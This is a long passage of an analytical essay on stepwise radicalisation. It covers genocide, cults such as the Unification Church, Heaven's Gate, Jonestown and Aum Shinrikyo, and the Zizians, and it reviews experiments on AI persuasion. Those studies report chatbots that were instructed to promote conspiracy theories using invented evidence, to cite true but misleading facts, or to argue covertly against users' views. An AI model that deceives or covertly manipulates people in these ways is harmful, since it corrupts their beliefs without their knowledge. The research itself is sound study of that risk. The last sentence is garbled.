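An early act can lead to a later one without changing the person's beliefs. Anna might post the manager's address and regret it, but stay in the movement because the police are looking for her. A biographer who knows only that she later committed another crime can't tell whether she stayed for that reason or because she came to believe the manager deserved it. The difference matters for prevention, because an offer of leniency might bring her home if she regrets what she did but would do little if she thinks it was right.

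### Genocide and change through one's own acts

In *The Roots of Evil* (1989), the psychologist Ervin Staub argued that people's own acts change them. He compared the Holocaust with the Armenian genocide, the mass killings in Cambodia and the disappearances in Argentina, and concluded that societies move along a "continuum of destruction". People who harm others a little come to think less of them, and what they have already done makes greater harm seem acceptable. In Germany the state dismissed Jews from public jobs in 1933, stripped them of citizenship in 1935, organised attacks on their homes, shops and synagogues in 1938, and began mass shootings in 1941.

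Staub thought bystanders changed too. Each time they did nothing, they had another reason to see the victims as deserving their fate, and the perpetrators took their silence as approval. He also found the pattern among rescuers. Some people who agreed to hide a family for a night later took much greater risks and came to see helping as part of who they were. If he is right, small steps can lead people toward helping as readily as toward harm, and someone who wanted to protect Anna could use them too.

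The pattern is plain in Staub's evidence about whole societies, but it is less clear that each killer took the same path. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion made up largely of middle-aged men from Hamburg. At Józefów in Poland in July 1942, their commander ordered them to shoot about 1,500 Jewish women, children and old people. He first offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen stepped out. Browning estimated that 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the shooting avoided it in some way, and the rest killed.

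Part of the battalion had earlier guarded deportation trains, but for many of the men nothing in between prepared them for the morning at Józefów. This counts against the idea that each person has to be led to violence step by step. Germany itself had been radicalizing in steps for nine years, and the men had heard its propaganda all that time, so they didn't start where an ordinary person would have started in 1932. What happened afterwards fits Staub well, because many of the men were sick or distressed after Józefów and later killings came more easily to them. Their values could have changed, or their disgust could have dulled. Postwar interrogations are a poor way to find out which, because the men had every reason to make excuses.

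### The people missing from the record

Nearly all the evidence so far starts with people who did join violent movements. Suppose that 10,000 people in a region go to meetings like Anna's, that 100 people there commit arson for the cause, and that 90 of the arsonists had been to the meetings. More than 99% of the people who attended, 9,910 of them, did not commit arson. But a researcher who studies only the arsonists will find that 90% of them had attended, which makes the meetings look like a first step toward arson.

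Life histories of people who joined violent movements leave out those who signed petitions and sat in the road but went no further. Social scientists call this selecting on the outcome. Without those people, researchers cannot compare the gradual route into violence with the direct one.

Klausen and colleagues defend studying terrorists without a comparison group. They roughly estimate that there are at most 300 homegrown Muslim terrorists among about 3 million American Muslims, or 1 in 10,000, and argue that nobody can draw reliable statistical conclusions from such a rare outcome. They also ask who the comparison group should be, since comparing terrorists with all young Muslims makes a whole community look suspect. The second argument is better, because a comparison can work however rare the outcome is. Medical researchers study rare diseases by comparing patients with similar people who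 stayed healthy. The natural comparison here is with people who took the same early steps and stopped.

McCauley and Moskalenko describe a 2010 study in which Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims from the same five countries who held radical views but were not violent. Both groups felt excluded to some degree and distrusted their governments. The non-violent radicals were more likely to have taken part in political protest, and the terrorists had a shallower understanding of Islam. The sample is small, but if protest were an early step toward violence, the terrorists should have been more likely to have protested.

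Life histories also depend on memory. Klausen and colleagues note that jihadists often date their calling earlier than it began, and Mohamud claimed that he became interested in violent jihad at fifteen. Defendants who hope for a lighter sentence have reason to say they were led along, while committed militants would rather say they chose freely. Klausen points out that court files also omit much of what a biographer would want, such as childhood trauma, because it has no bearing on guilt. When her coders had good information on a case but found no evidence of a particular behaviour, they assumed that it had not happened.

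The sociologist Doug McAdam came closest to tracing the people who dropped out, though he studied a non-violent movement. In 1964 about a thousand people, mostly white Northern students, applied to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi, where they risked beatings and death. McAdam found the applications and compared 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted and then withdrew. The two groups held similar views, but those who went had more experience of activism and closer ties to others who were going.

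Two decades later, McAdam traced some of the applicants who had gone to Mississippi and some who had not. Those who had gone were still more politically active. The summer may have changed them, as Staub would expect, but they had also been more active and better connected before they went, and McAdam could adjust only for the differences recorded on the application forms.

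## Field studies of recruitment into high-control groups

McAdam identified dropouts from old application forms, while Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, could count them as they left. In the 1970s she began a long study of the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Newspapers called its members Moonies and said the church brainwashed them. The church is a good test of the gradual route because it took recruits through a regular series of stages.

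### From dinner to full-time membership

Practice varied between countries and even between centres. The table gives the usual order, with what a recruit in California often didn't know yet.

| Stage | What happened | What recruits often didn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation | Friendly young people asked a stranger to dinner | That the hosts belonged to Moon's church |
| Weekend workshop | Lectures, games and constant company | Who the lectures were leading up to |
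| Workshops of 7 and then 21 days | The full doctrine, and practice in recruiting others | How much of their lives membership would take |
| Membership | Long days of selling flowers and seeking recruits, and later marriage to a partner Moon had chosen | |

The lectures also went in steps. In *The Unification Church*, Barker (2018) summarises the doctrine, which begins with the creation and the fall of Adam and Eve. It then turns to Jesus, who was supposed to marry and have sinless children but was killed first, and draws parallels between the centuries before and after him. The last chapter concludes that a new Messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930, and Moon was born there in 1920. In *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, a review of Barker's book on the church, Sexton (1984) writes that Moon gave his followers the year and left them to work out that he was the Messiah.

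Some recruits moved through the stages very quickly. The New York Review of Books describes Chris Edwards, a graduate who became a full-time member barely six weeks after his first dinner with the group. He spent part of his induction at its camp near Boonville, California, and when he phoned home, another member listened in. A recruit who spoke to The Harvard Crimson had joined the "Creative Community Project". On about the fifth day he learned from a book he wasn't supposed to see that his hosts were the Unification Church. He stayed for a while anyway because he was enjoying himself so much.

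That recruit's story fits the attachment version of the claim, because he already liked the people by the time he learned the name that might have put him off at the start. But the name had also been concealed from him, and it is hard to say how much attachment and concealment each contributed. Sexton reports that 18% of American members had not realised whose church it was until after they joined. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter, who also studied the church, gathered from members that deception had brought in about half the recruits at its peak in the early 1970s. Still, anyone who sold flowers for Moon all day for a year must have known whom they were selling them for, so concealment can explain the first few weeks of membership but little after that.

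The pressure at the workshops was real, though milder than the newspapers suggested. Hosts never left guests alone and gave them little time to think. In San Francisco, Barker received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend", and at another Californian camp the staff asked guests to recount their dreams before breakfast and interpreted them. A student at a seven-day workshop in Barrytown, New York, later said that he and four others got round this by meeting secretly at night to smoke and compare notes. Within two days they were openly refusing to have a member beside them at all times. When he wanted to leave, his hosts promised to call a taxi and didn't, and then his backpack went missing. As far as he knew, none of the five joined.

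### How many people joined

Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, reports that 90% of them did not join. Most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years, so fewer than 5% of the original group were still members by then. Galanter followed 104 potential converts in the United States around the same time, and Barker calls the results remarkably similar.

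She concluded that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed. This mattered to families because "deprogrammers" were charging them large sums to kidnap their adult children and hold them until they gave up the faith. She also thought the kidnappings could backfire, since many victims returned to the church more committed than before.

Defenders of the mind-control explanation replied that keeping nearly 4% of people after such brief contact was remarkable. By their estimate, only about 1% of the audience at a crusade by the American evangelist Billy Graham came forward when he invited them to. Those people then returned to their jobs and families, whereas the people who joined Moon's movement became full-time missionaries. The defenders added that no responsible advocate of the theory had ever said that mind control works on everybody.

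The comparison with Graham is weaker than it looks. People who agree to spend a weekend with a religious group have already shown more interest than people in a stadium seat, and many in Graham's audiences were already Christians. Barker's figures show that most people resisted, but they don't answer the main question, which is how many of the 100 joiners would have joined without the pressure. To find that out, someone would have had to give half the guests the same workshop and lectures without chaperones.

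If a method works on one guest in ten, the explanation also has to include what is different about that guest. Barker compared members with people who had left after a workshop and with a control group. The members were no more disturbed and no less educated than other people, and they often came from happy families. When asked what their ideals had been when they met the church, they were more likely than the others to choose "something" without knowing what. The workshops therefore worked partly by finding people who were already looking.

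The camp at Boonville may have been more effective than anything Barker saw in London. Michael Langone, a psychologist who has spent much of his career helping former members of such groups, writes that its recruiters were systematic and relatively successful (Langone, 2005). He adds that some English members considered their American counterparts fanatics, and argues that Boonville shaped what worried parents and therapists believed about cults in general. In a 1986 survey of 426 former cult members, 44% came from the Unification Church, and deprogrammers had worked on about 70% of the sample. In Langone's own later survey of about 300 people from 101 groups, 60% had left without an intervention, and deprogrammers had worked on 13%.

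Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, reviews several studies in which people who had been deprogrammed described their old group much more harshly than people who had left on their own. Deprogrammers taught their clients that the group had manipulated them, so the clients' later accounts of manipulation, including accounts of being led in by small steps, are weak evidence that it happened.

### What joiners have in common

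The best-known model of religious conversion also comes from a study of this church, when it was a tiny sect on the American West Coast. *Becoming a World-Saver*, by the sociologists Lofland and Stark (1965), describes seven conditions that must all be met. A convert (1) feels lasting and acute tension, (2) looks for religious solutions to it and so (3) becomes a religious seeker. He then (4) meets the group at a turning point in his life, (5) forms a bond with one or more members and (6) has weak ties to outsiders, or loses them. To become someone the group can rely on, he must also (7) spend a great deal of time with members.

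Lofland and Stark's model of conversion is a sequence of seven conditions. The steps are not small requests or concessions, and none concerns an argument that the recruit comes to accept. Later researchers tried to apply the model to other groups, which somewhat annoyed Lofland, since he and Stark had never said it was general. Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, compared ten such case studies, of groups including Hare Krishnas, Mormons and believers in UFOs. Only the bond with members and intensive contact with them seemed indispensable.

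That favours the attachment version over the other two, but less strongly than it first seems to. Studies of converts, like life histories of terrorists, select on the outcome, and nearly all religious groups consist of people who like each other and meet often.

### Thought reform and the cost of leaving

The idea of brainwashing goes back to the Korean War, when a few American prisoners appeared to side with their Communist captors. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through "thought reform" in Chinese prisons and colleges, and in 1961 he published a list of eight features that such places shared.

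| Lifton's term | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Milieu control | The group controls what members hear, read and say |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events so that they look like fate or providence |
| Demand for purity | Everything is either pure or evil, and members always fall short |
| Cult of confession | Members confess again and again, in front of others |
| Sacred science | Nobody may question the doctrine, which supposedly has the certainty of science |
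| Loading the language | Stock phrases put an end to discussion |
| Doctrine over person | When experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience must be wrong |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides whose life counts |

Lifton's list describes places that people can't easily leave, and it has little to do with how they get there. He also found that hardly any of the Westerners he interviewed remained convinced Communists once they were free.

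Psychologists disagreed about whether the idea applies to religious groups whose members are free to leave. An American Psychological Association task force led by the clinical psychologist Margaret Singer said it did. In May 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*. Most sociologists agreed with Barker.

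The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version of the brainwashing idea. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he recast brainwashing as one explanation of why people find it hard to leave. Zablocki (2005) reprints the full theory, which has twelve hypotheses, none about recruitment. Zablocki assumes that an attractive group will always find recruits, and tries to explain how some of them become "deployable agents", people who go on obeying when nobody is watching. In his account, the group first strips away a member's old convictions and friendships, then has them imitate the group, and finally brings them to feel reborn. Throughout, it alternates attack with affection and demands repeated confessions.

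The result is a high exit cost, which Zablocki measures by the size of the bribe it would take to get the member to leave. His critic Dick Anthony objected that all brainwashing theories rest on a hidden assumption that people lose their free will, which nobody can test. Zablocki answered that he uses "free" as an economist would, to mean that the exit cost isn't high. That answer seems right, and it makes the theory much less sinister. It also makes the theory look more like an account of marriage or military service, so Zablocki needs the stripping and confessing to distinguish brainwashing from these.

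Exit costs explain how a group can ask more and more of the same person. Suppose Anna would give up the weekly meetings at rung 2 for $500. By rung 4 she and all her friends live in the shared house, and it would take $50,000 for her to leave. If she goes along with any demand that seems less bad to her than leaving, the group can now ask for something a hundred times worse than it could at rung 2.

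Escalation of this sort works better on members than on guests, because a guest at a first dinner loses nothing by going home. Stephen Kent, a sociologist generally critical of such groups, likewise sees brainwashing as a way to keep members rather than recruit them. If that is right, small steps do more to explain why people stay than why they join.

Even so, Barker's figures show that groups often fail to keep their recruits, since most of those who joined in London left within two years. She has also found that a large majority of the first children born into the Unification Church have since left. Leaving can still be very painful. In *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed 18 people who had left strict religious communities in Finland, and they described fear, guilt and grief. Interviews with people who left can't show how many others stayed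 because they dreaded this distress.

### Choices inside a closed group

Janja Lalich, a sociologist who once belonged to a high-control political group, thinks members do choose, but among options the group has narrowed. She calls this bounded choice. Her main case is Heaven's Gate, whose 39 members killed themselves in a California mansion in March 1997. *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) draws on interviews with former members and on the group's writings and recordings.

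Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, who led the group, began in 1975 by promising followers a ride on a spaceship to a higher world. In April 1976 they gathered everyone at a campsite in Wyoming and introduced strict rules. Members had to report to a central post every twelve minutes in case the leaders needed something, and at times they wore hoods over their heads. At least half of the followers soon left. As the sceptics drifted away, resistance weakened and the rules got stricter, until there was even one for how much toothpaste to use. Applewhite and Nettles rarely gave orders. They said what they thought or planned to do and told members to decide for themselves, though everyone knew which decision was expected.

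In Heaven's Gate, sorting and escalation worked together, as each new rule removed the people who would have objected to the next one. This process needs only a few people who accept every step, since those who refuse aren't there to argue. Lalich thinks that, beyond this sorting, those who remained could no longer imagine a life outside.

The doctrine also changed. At first, members expected to board the spaceship alive, in transformed bodies. Nettles's death from cancer in 1985 was hard to reconcile with that promise. Applewhite then taught that the body was only a vehicle, which the soul could leave behind. Members could now think of suicide as a departure, though they did not act on the idea for another twelve years.

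Outward obedience may hide considerable doubt. The sociologist Robert Balch joined the same group undercover for seven weeks in 1975 and later interviewed 36 people who had dropped out. His observations behind the scenes led him to question the popular picture of conversion. Greil and Rudy draw from his work a warning against assuming that everyone who acts like a convert has become one. An observer who watched Anna at a house meeting could easily make this mistake.

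### Rehearsals in the Peoples Temple

Suicide also grew into a doctrine in the Peoples Temple, an American church led by Jim Jones. By the mid-1970s Jones was talking about it to an inner circle in California, and he once gave them wine and then told them it was poisoned. In 1977 he moved most of the church to Jonestown, a settlement in the jungle of Guyana, where he called the whole community to emergency meetings he named "white nights". Deborah Layton, who escaped in 1978, swore in a statement that June that everyone, including children, had once lined up to drink a small glass of red liquid and been told they would die within 45 minutes. When the time was up, Jones said it had been a test of loyalty.

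On 18 November 1978 gunmen from the Temple killed the US congressman Leo Ryan, who had come to investigate, and four others. Over 900 people died at Jonestown a few hours later, most of them from cyanide. Barker notes that the community had rehearsed the ritual several times, that nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and that the poisoning began with babies, who had the poison squirted down their throats.

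It is uncertain how the suicide rehearsals at Jonestown affected members, although they look like the clearest example of step-by-step persuasion in this literature. They may have made the idea of dying together familiar. They also taught members that the drink was harmless and that refusing it in public was dangerous, so some may have joined the last queue believing it was another test. Those members had not accepted that they should die, and neither had the children. On the recording of the final meeting, a member named Christine Miller argues that the children deserve to live, and the crowd shouts her down. She was in a jungle, surrounded by armed guards, and an account of Jonestown that focuses on persuasion is likely to understate the guards' role.

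Before 1978, the groups that warned the public about cults had not written about the Peoples Temple, a church that had grown more extreme for years while they watched others.

### How Aum Shinrikyo justified killing

The doctrine of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, can be traced almost year by year. The group began in the 1980s as a yoga school under Shoko Asahara. He borrowed the word "poa" from Tibetan Buddhism, where it refers to guiding a person's consciousness to a better rebirth at death. In talks from 1987, he briefly raised the idea that a great master might kill someone for that person's own good, which was purely hypothetical at the time.

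Members meanwhile put themselves through severe training to get rid of bad karma, and leaders began to impose it on others for their supposed benefit. In September 1988 one man died during the training, apparently by accident. Asahara wanted the government to recognise Aum as a religion, so senior members burned the body in secret. Shuji Taguchi, who knew about the death, tried to leave a few months later, and they strangled him. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was helping members' families, along with his wife and baby son. By now the group described killing as poa, reasoning that its victims were accumulating bad karma and would be better off dead. In 1994 Aum tested the nerve gas sarin on a residential district in Matsumoto, killing seven people, and in March 1995 it killed 13 in a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

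Each killing made the next easier to justify, much as in the slippery slope McCauley and Moskalenko describe. The teaching also seems to have become more extreme partly because Asahara needed it to justify what had already happened. In a book on Aum's violence, Ian Reader likewise traces the later murders to the coercion of members during training. Taguchi could have gone to the police, so his murder also had an obvious motive that didn't depend on doctrine.

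Very few people went through all of these steps. Aum had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, and most of them knew nothing about the killings. The men who released the sarin came from a small circle that Asahara had promoted for their devotion, so he had selected them over years for their willingness to obey him. They were not ordinary members of the public persuaded to kill in a few steps.

### The Zizians

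In these groups, affection, isolation or fear could explain most of what members did. That explanation fits the so-called Zizians less well, because argument drew them together. The press named them after Ziz LaSota, who blogged as Ziz. They came out of the rationalist community, a network of people, many in the San Francisco Bay Area, who read Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and worry about the dangers of AI. Most were vegans who regarded the killing of animals as a vast atrocity.

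Part of their thinking came from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. They reasoned that a person who gives in to threats will attract more of them, so it is better to be known as someone who never gives in. They concluded that one should resist every threat whatever the consequences, even when resisting a particular one will be a disaster. The first two steps are sensible. The third works only if the other side knows about the policy and is deterred by it, and a landlord or a police officer has usually never heard of it. A listener can miss this kind of flaw, and the earlier advice to distrust an abhorrent conclusion is meant for such cases.

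The authorities have linked six deaths to the group. In November 2022 Curtis Lind, a landlord in Vallejo, California, who was trying to evict some of its members, was badly wounded with a sword. He shot two of his attackers, and one died. Prosecutors charged two people with attempting to murder him. A month later, in Pennsylvania, someone shot and killed the parents of another associate. In January 2025 Lind was stabbed to death, and prosecutors charged a man with his murder. Three days later a US Border Patrol agent and a member of the group died in a shootout in Vermont, and prosecutors charged a second associate over the agent's death. As of autumn 2025 LaSota faced gun and trespass charges but had not been charged with murder. These charges are accusations, and a trial may never settle whether any argument on the blog played a part in the deaths.

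Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, asked in a 2025 *Asterisk* essay why the community had produced several small groups of this kind. Brennan starts with a promise that readers find in Yudkowsky's essays, that learning an art of thinking will make them exceptional and let them help decide humanity's future. The promise attracts people who are unhappy and searching, rather like those who told Barker that they wanted "something". But Brennan puts much of the blame on how the groups lived. Members cut themselves off from outsiders, believed that their actions had enormous stakes, and spent long hours picking apart each other's minds, with little in their work that could prove them wrong.

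On this account, the arguments needed the same conditions as the Unification Church's lectures to persuade people. The Zizians shared boats and trucks as well as beliefs, and several had broken with their families. Many people read LaSota's blog at home, and a handful are accused of violence. That group is too small and unusual to show whether the arguments persuaded them or only gave them a way to describe what they were already prepared to do.

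## Experiments in which chatbots try to change people's minds

Nobody can separate the Zizians' arguments from the life they shared, but chatbot experiments remove nearly everything except the arguments. Participants type to a program for a few minutes, usually about politics, and researchers randomly assign each person a program. These experiments are a good test of the argument version of the claim, but we learn little from them about attachment or acts, because participants don't have time to grow fond of anyone and rarely do anything more serious than give away a few pence.

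### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had a record of changing minds. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. The table shows how much further opinions moved than in a comparison group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

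| Persuader | Shift in points |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI | about 13 |

Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

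The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The full-speed AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation (r = 0.05) to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up.

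A listener who cannot check 37 claims in 14 minutes is in much the same position as the judge of one of Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated arguments, and the AI didn't need to lead her there in small steps.

An earlier and larger study by Hackenburg's team, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that a conversation with an AI moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a single written message from the same AI. Simon's review of this research, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), notes that packing answers with facts worked well in that study, while tailoring them to a person's attitudes and demographics did little. This is weak evidence against the effectiveness of stepwise persuasion, which depends on fitting each step to the listener's current views. But the study tailored answers to what people were like at the start, and a chatbot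 that followed someone's changing views for months might do better.

People also seem to defend their views less against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was human. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many said an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it.

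The effect extends to behaviour, at least for small acts. In Hackenburg's last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Several of the same researchers report in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) that conversations with an AI also led people to take political actions, such as signing petitions. But the fact-heavy conversations that were best at changing opinions were less effective at getting people to act. This fits McCauley and Moskalenko's separation of opinion from action, and it means that a chatbot could probably get Anna to rung 1, though she was willing to go that far anyway.

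### Belief in conspiracy theories

Policy proposals are a mild test because reasonable people disagree about them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested conspiracy theories, which are mostly false. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about and rate it from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Each person then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. The first three experiments used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the fourth used newer models.

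| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the chatbots were about as good at strengthening false beliefs as at weakening them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards made no measurable difference in GPT-4o. One participant started out 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The standard model gave the participant invented evidence, and by the end of the conversation the participant was 99% sure and was writing about standing up to those in power.

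The instruction to be accurate cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the helpful one almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't really argue for the theory. Often it began by laying out true facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in those conversations fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had some success by choosing true but misleading facts. Barnes and Christiano saw human debaters do the same thing. Checking each claim will not catch this tactic, even if a fact-checker does it.

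Developers can also add this kind of safeguard while building a model. Researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, but it mostly did not follow the instruction, and people who discussed a theory with it believed that theory 14 points less afterward.

If a chatbot had misled participants, the researchers told them afterwards, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment this brought belief down by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The correction came within minutes, so the result doesn't show how easily people would give up a belief they had held for a year and built friendships around.

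The participants were also often reluctant to share their new belief. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. Arguing against a theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Arguing for it raised that proportion by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite statistically significant, and had no detectable effect with Gemini.

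These results are strong evidence that an AI can mislead people, but they don't support stepwise persuasion in particular. The chatbots usually argued for their side from the first reply, and this direct approach worked. Participants started near the middle of the scale, at about 55 out of 100, because they had picked theories they were unsure about. Nobody in the study ended up believing something they would have rejected outright at the beginning, except perhaps a few who said they were unsure out of politeness. The direct approach may work on undecided people but fail on those who start at 2 or 3, and small steps may be needed only for them.

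### Judgements of right and wrong

Anna's path depends less on facts than on what she is willing to call wrong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot can change what people consider wrong. They showed 53 young people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, eight questionable acts, such as a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep, or a judge taking a case in which a friend is the defendant. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

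| What the chatbot did | First rating | Straight after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something else (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot moved moral judgements in both directions and that the effects grew over time. Participants' views on how severely to punish the wrongdoer changed little and inconsistently. People in the study found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the other one, which the researchers take as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person.

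The direction of persuasion is a bigger problem. The chatbot argued for leniency whenever the first rating was above 5 and for strictness whenever it was below 5. Ratings like these vary partly by chance. A person who gives an act an 8 on a bad day will probably give it something closer to her usual rating next time, and a person who gives it a 2 will probably go up. This regression to the mean moves ratings in the same direction as the chatbot's arguments. The comparison in the bottom row can't reveal it, because the high ratings that fall and the low ones that rise cancel out in the average.

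To address this problem, the researchers split the comparison ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Over five minutes neither group changed, but the ratings the chatbot had argued about did, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks the high comparison ratings also fell, without any persuasion. Some of the lasting change in the middle row is therefore probably chance, and there is little reason to believe that the effect grew. The supplementary tests compare the first rating with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third. That comparison, set against the matching unpersuaded ratings, would have shown how much of the effect lasted.

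The experiment also had no group that discussed the same act with a chatbot that took no side. Five minutes of thinking about why a teacher might use a ruler could by itself soften a harsh first reaction.

The chatbot was designed to argue toward the middle of the scale, or in a random direction if the first rating was exactly 5, so it never tried to make a strong view more extreme. On average, people who had thought an act seriously wrong still thought so two weeks later, and those who had thought it nearly acceptable still rated it below the midpoint. The researchers had also picked acts that people in a pilot study rated as moderately wrong. Even if the whole effect is real, the study is some evidence that moral judgements can shift in a few minutes, but it does not show how far they can be led.

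### What happens over weeks

A single conversation is much shorter than Anna's two years. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the closest thing to a long experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group got a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject naturally came up. The second got the same chatbot without the secret instructions. The third also got the ordinary chatbot, but had one conversation at the end in which it argued openly.

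The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert argument. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts are equivalent to about 21 and 1 percentage points.

This counts against the idea that a chatbot can gradually change people's minds without their noticing, but there are at least three reasons for the gap, with different implications. The subject may seldom have come up, since most people probably don't ask a chatbot about economic policy every week. Remarks slipped into answers about other things also contain few facts, and in Hackenburg's experiments the number of factual claims strongly affected how persuasive a chatbot was. Finally, the open conversation came last, so its effect had less time to fade than the effect of anything the covert chatbot said in the second week.

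The covert chatbot didn't persuade step by step either. It argued against the same view each time it had the chance, whereas a stepwise persuader would first win agreement to something small and then argue for something further. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the effectiveness of slow, hidden pressure on a subject people don't care much about. It is weaker evidence about someone who returns every evening to talk about the river.

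How quickly effects fade matters for any theory in which steps add up. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on their opinion scale over five weeks, leaving 57%. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

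If each conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the shift survives a month, the total shift from monthly conversations levels off at about 17 points (10 / 0.6), however long they continue. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, it levels off at about 49. On these assumptions, a persuader could move someone far only by talking to her often. But the calculation also assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which may not be true, because people who have heard an argument nine times may not move any further. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

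For the *Talk2AI* dataset, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had each of 770 Italian adults talk to one AI model about one topic, once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, maths anxiety, and health misinformation. After every session, participants reported how far their opinion had changed and how firmly they still held their original arguments, so researchers can follow each person from week to week.

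Talk2AI is a limited test of stepwise persuasion. The models had no position to argue for. Hidden instructions told them to point out fallacies in what the user said and not to let the user change the subject, while on-screen cards encouraged users to challenge the model. Participants reported their own opinion change, and there was no control group that skipped the conversations. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four weeks. People who found the chatbot irritating or alarming may well have dropped out, just as people who walked out of the Unification Church's workshops are missing from studies of converts.

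Most of these experiments also measure opinions only before and after a conversation, so they can't show whether people changed their minds at the first reply or a little at each one. The chemtrails conversation shows a person becoming bolder from message to message, but Costello and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

Pushing someone further in the direction she already leans may be harder than making her doubt. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken participants' stated views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations meant to weaken a view made people less confident for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen one had no detectable effect. This seems reassuring at first, since Anna starts out agreeing with the petition and the conversation appears to strengthen what she already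 thinks.

I would not lean on it too heavily, though, would be the natural reaction of anyone who has counted her rungs. 

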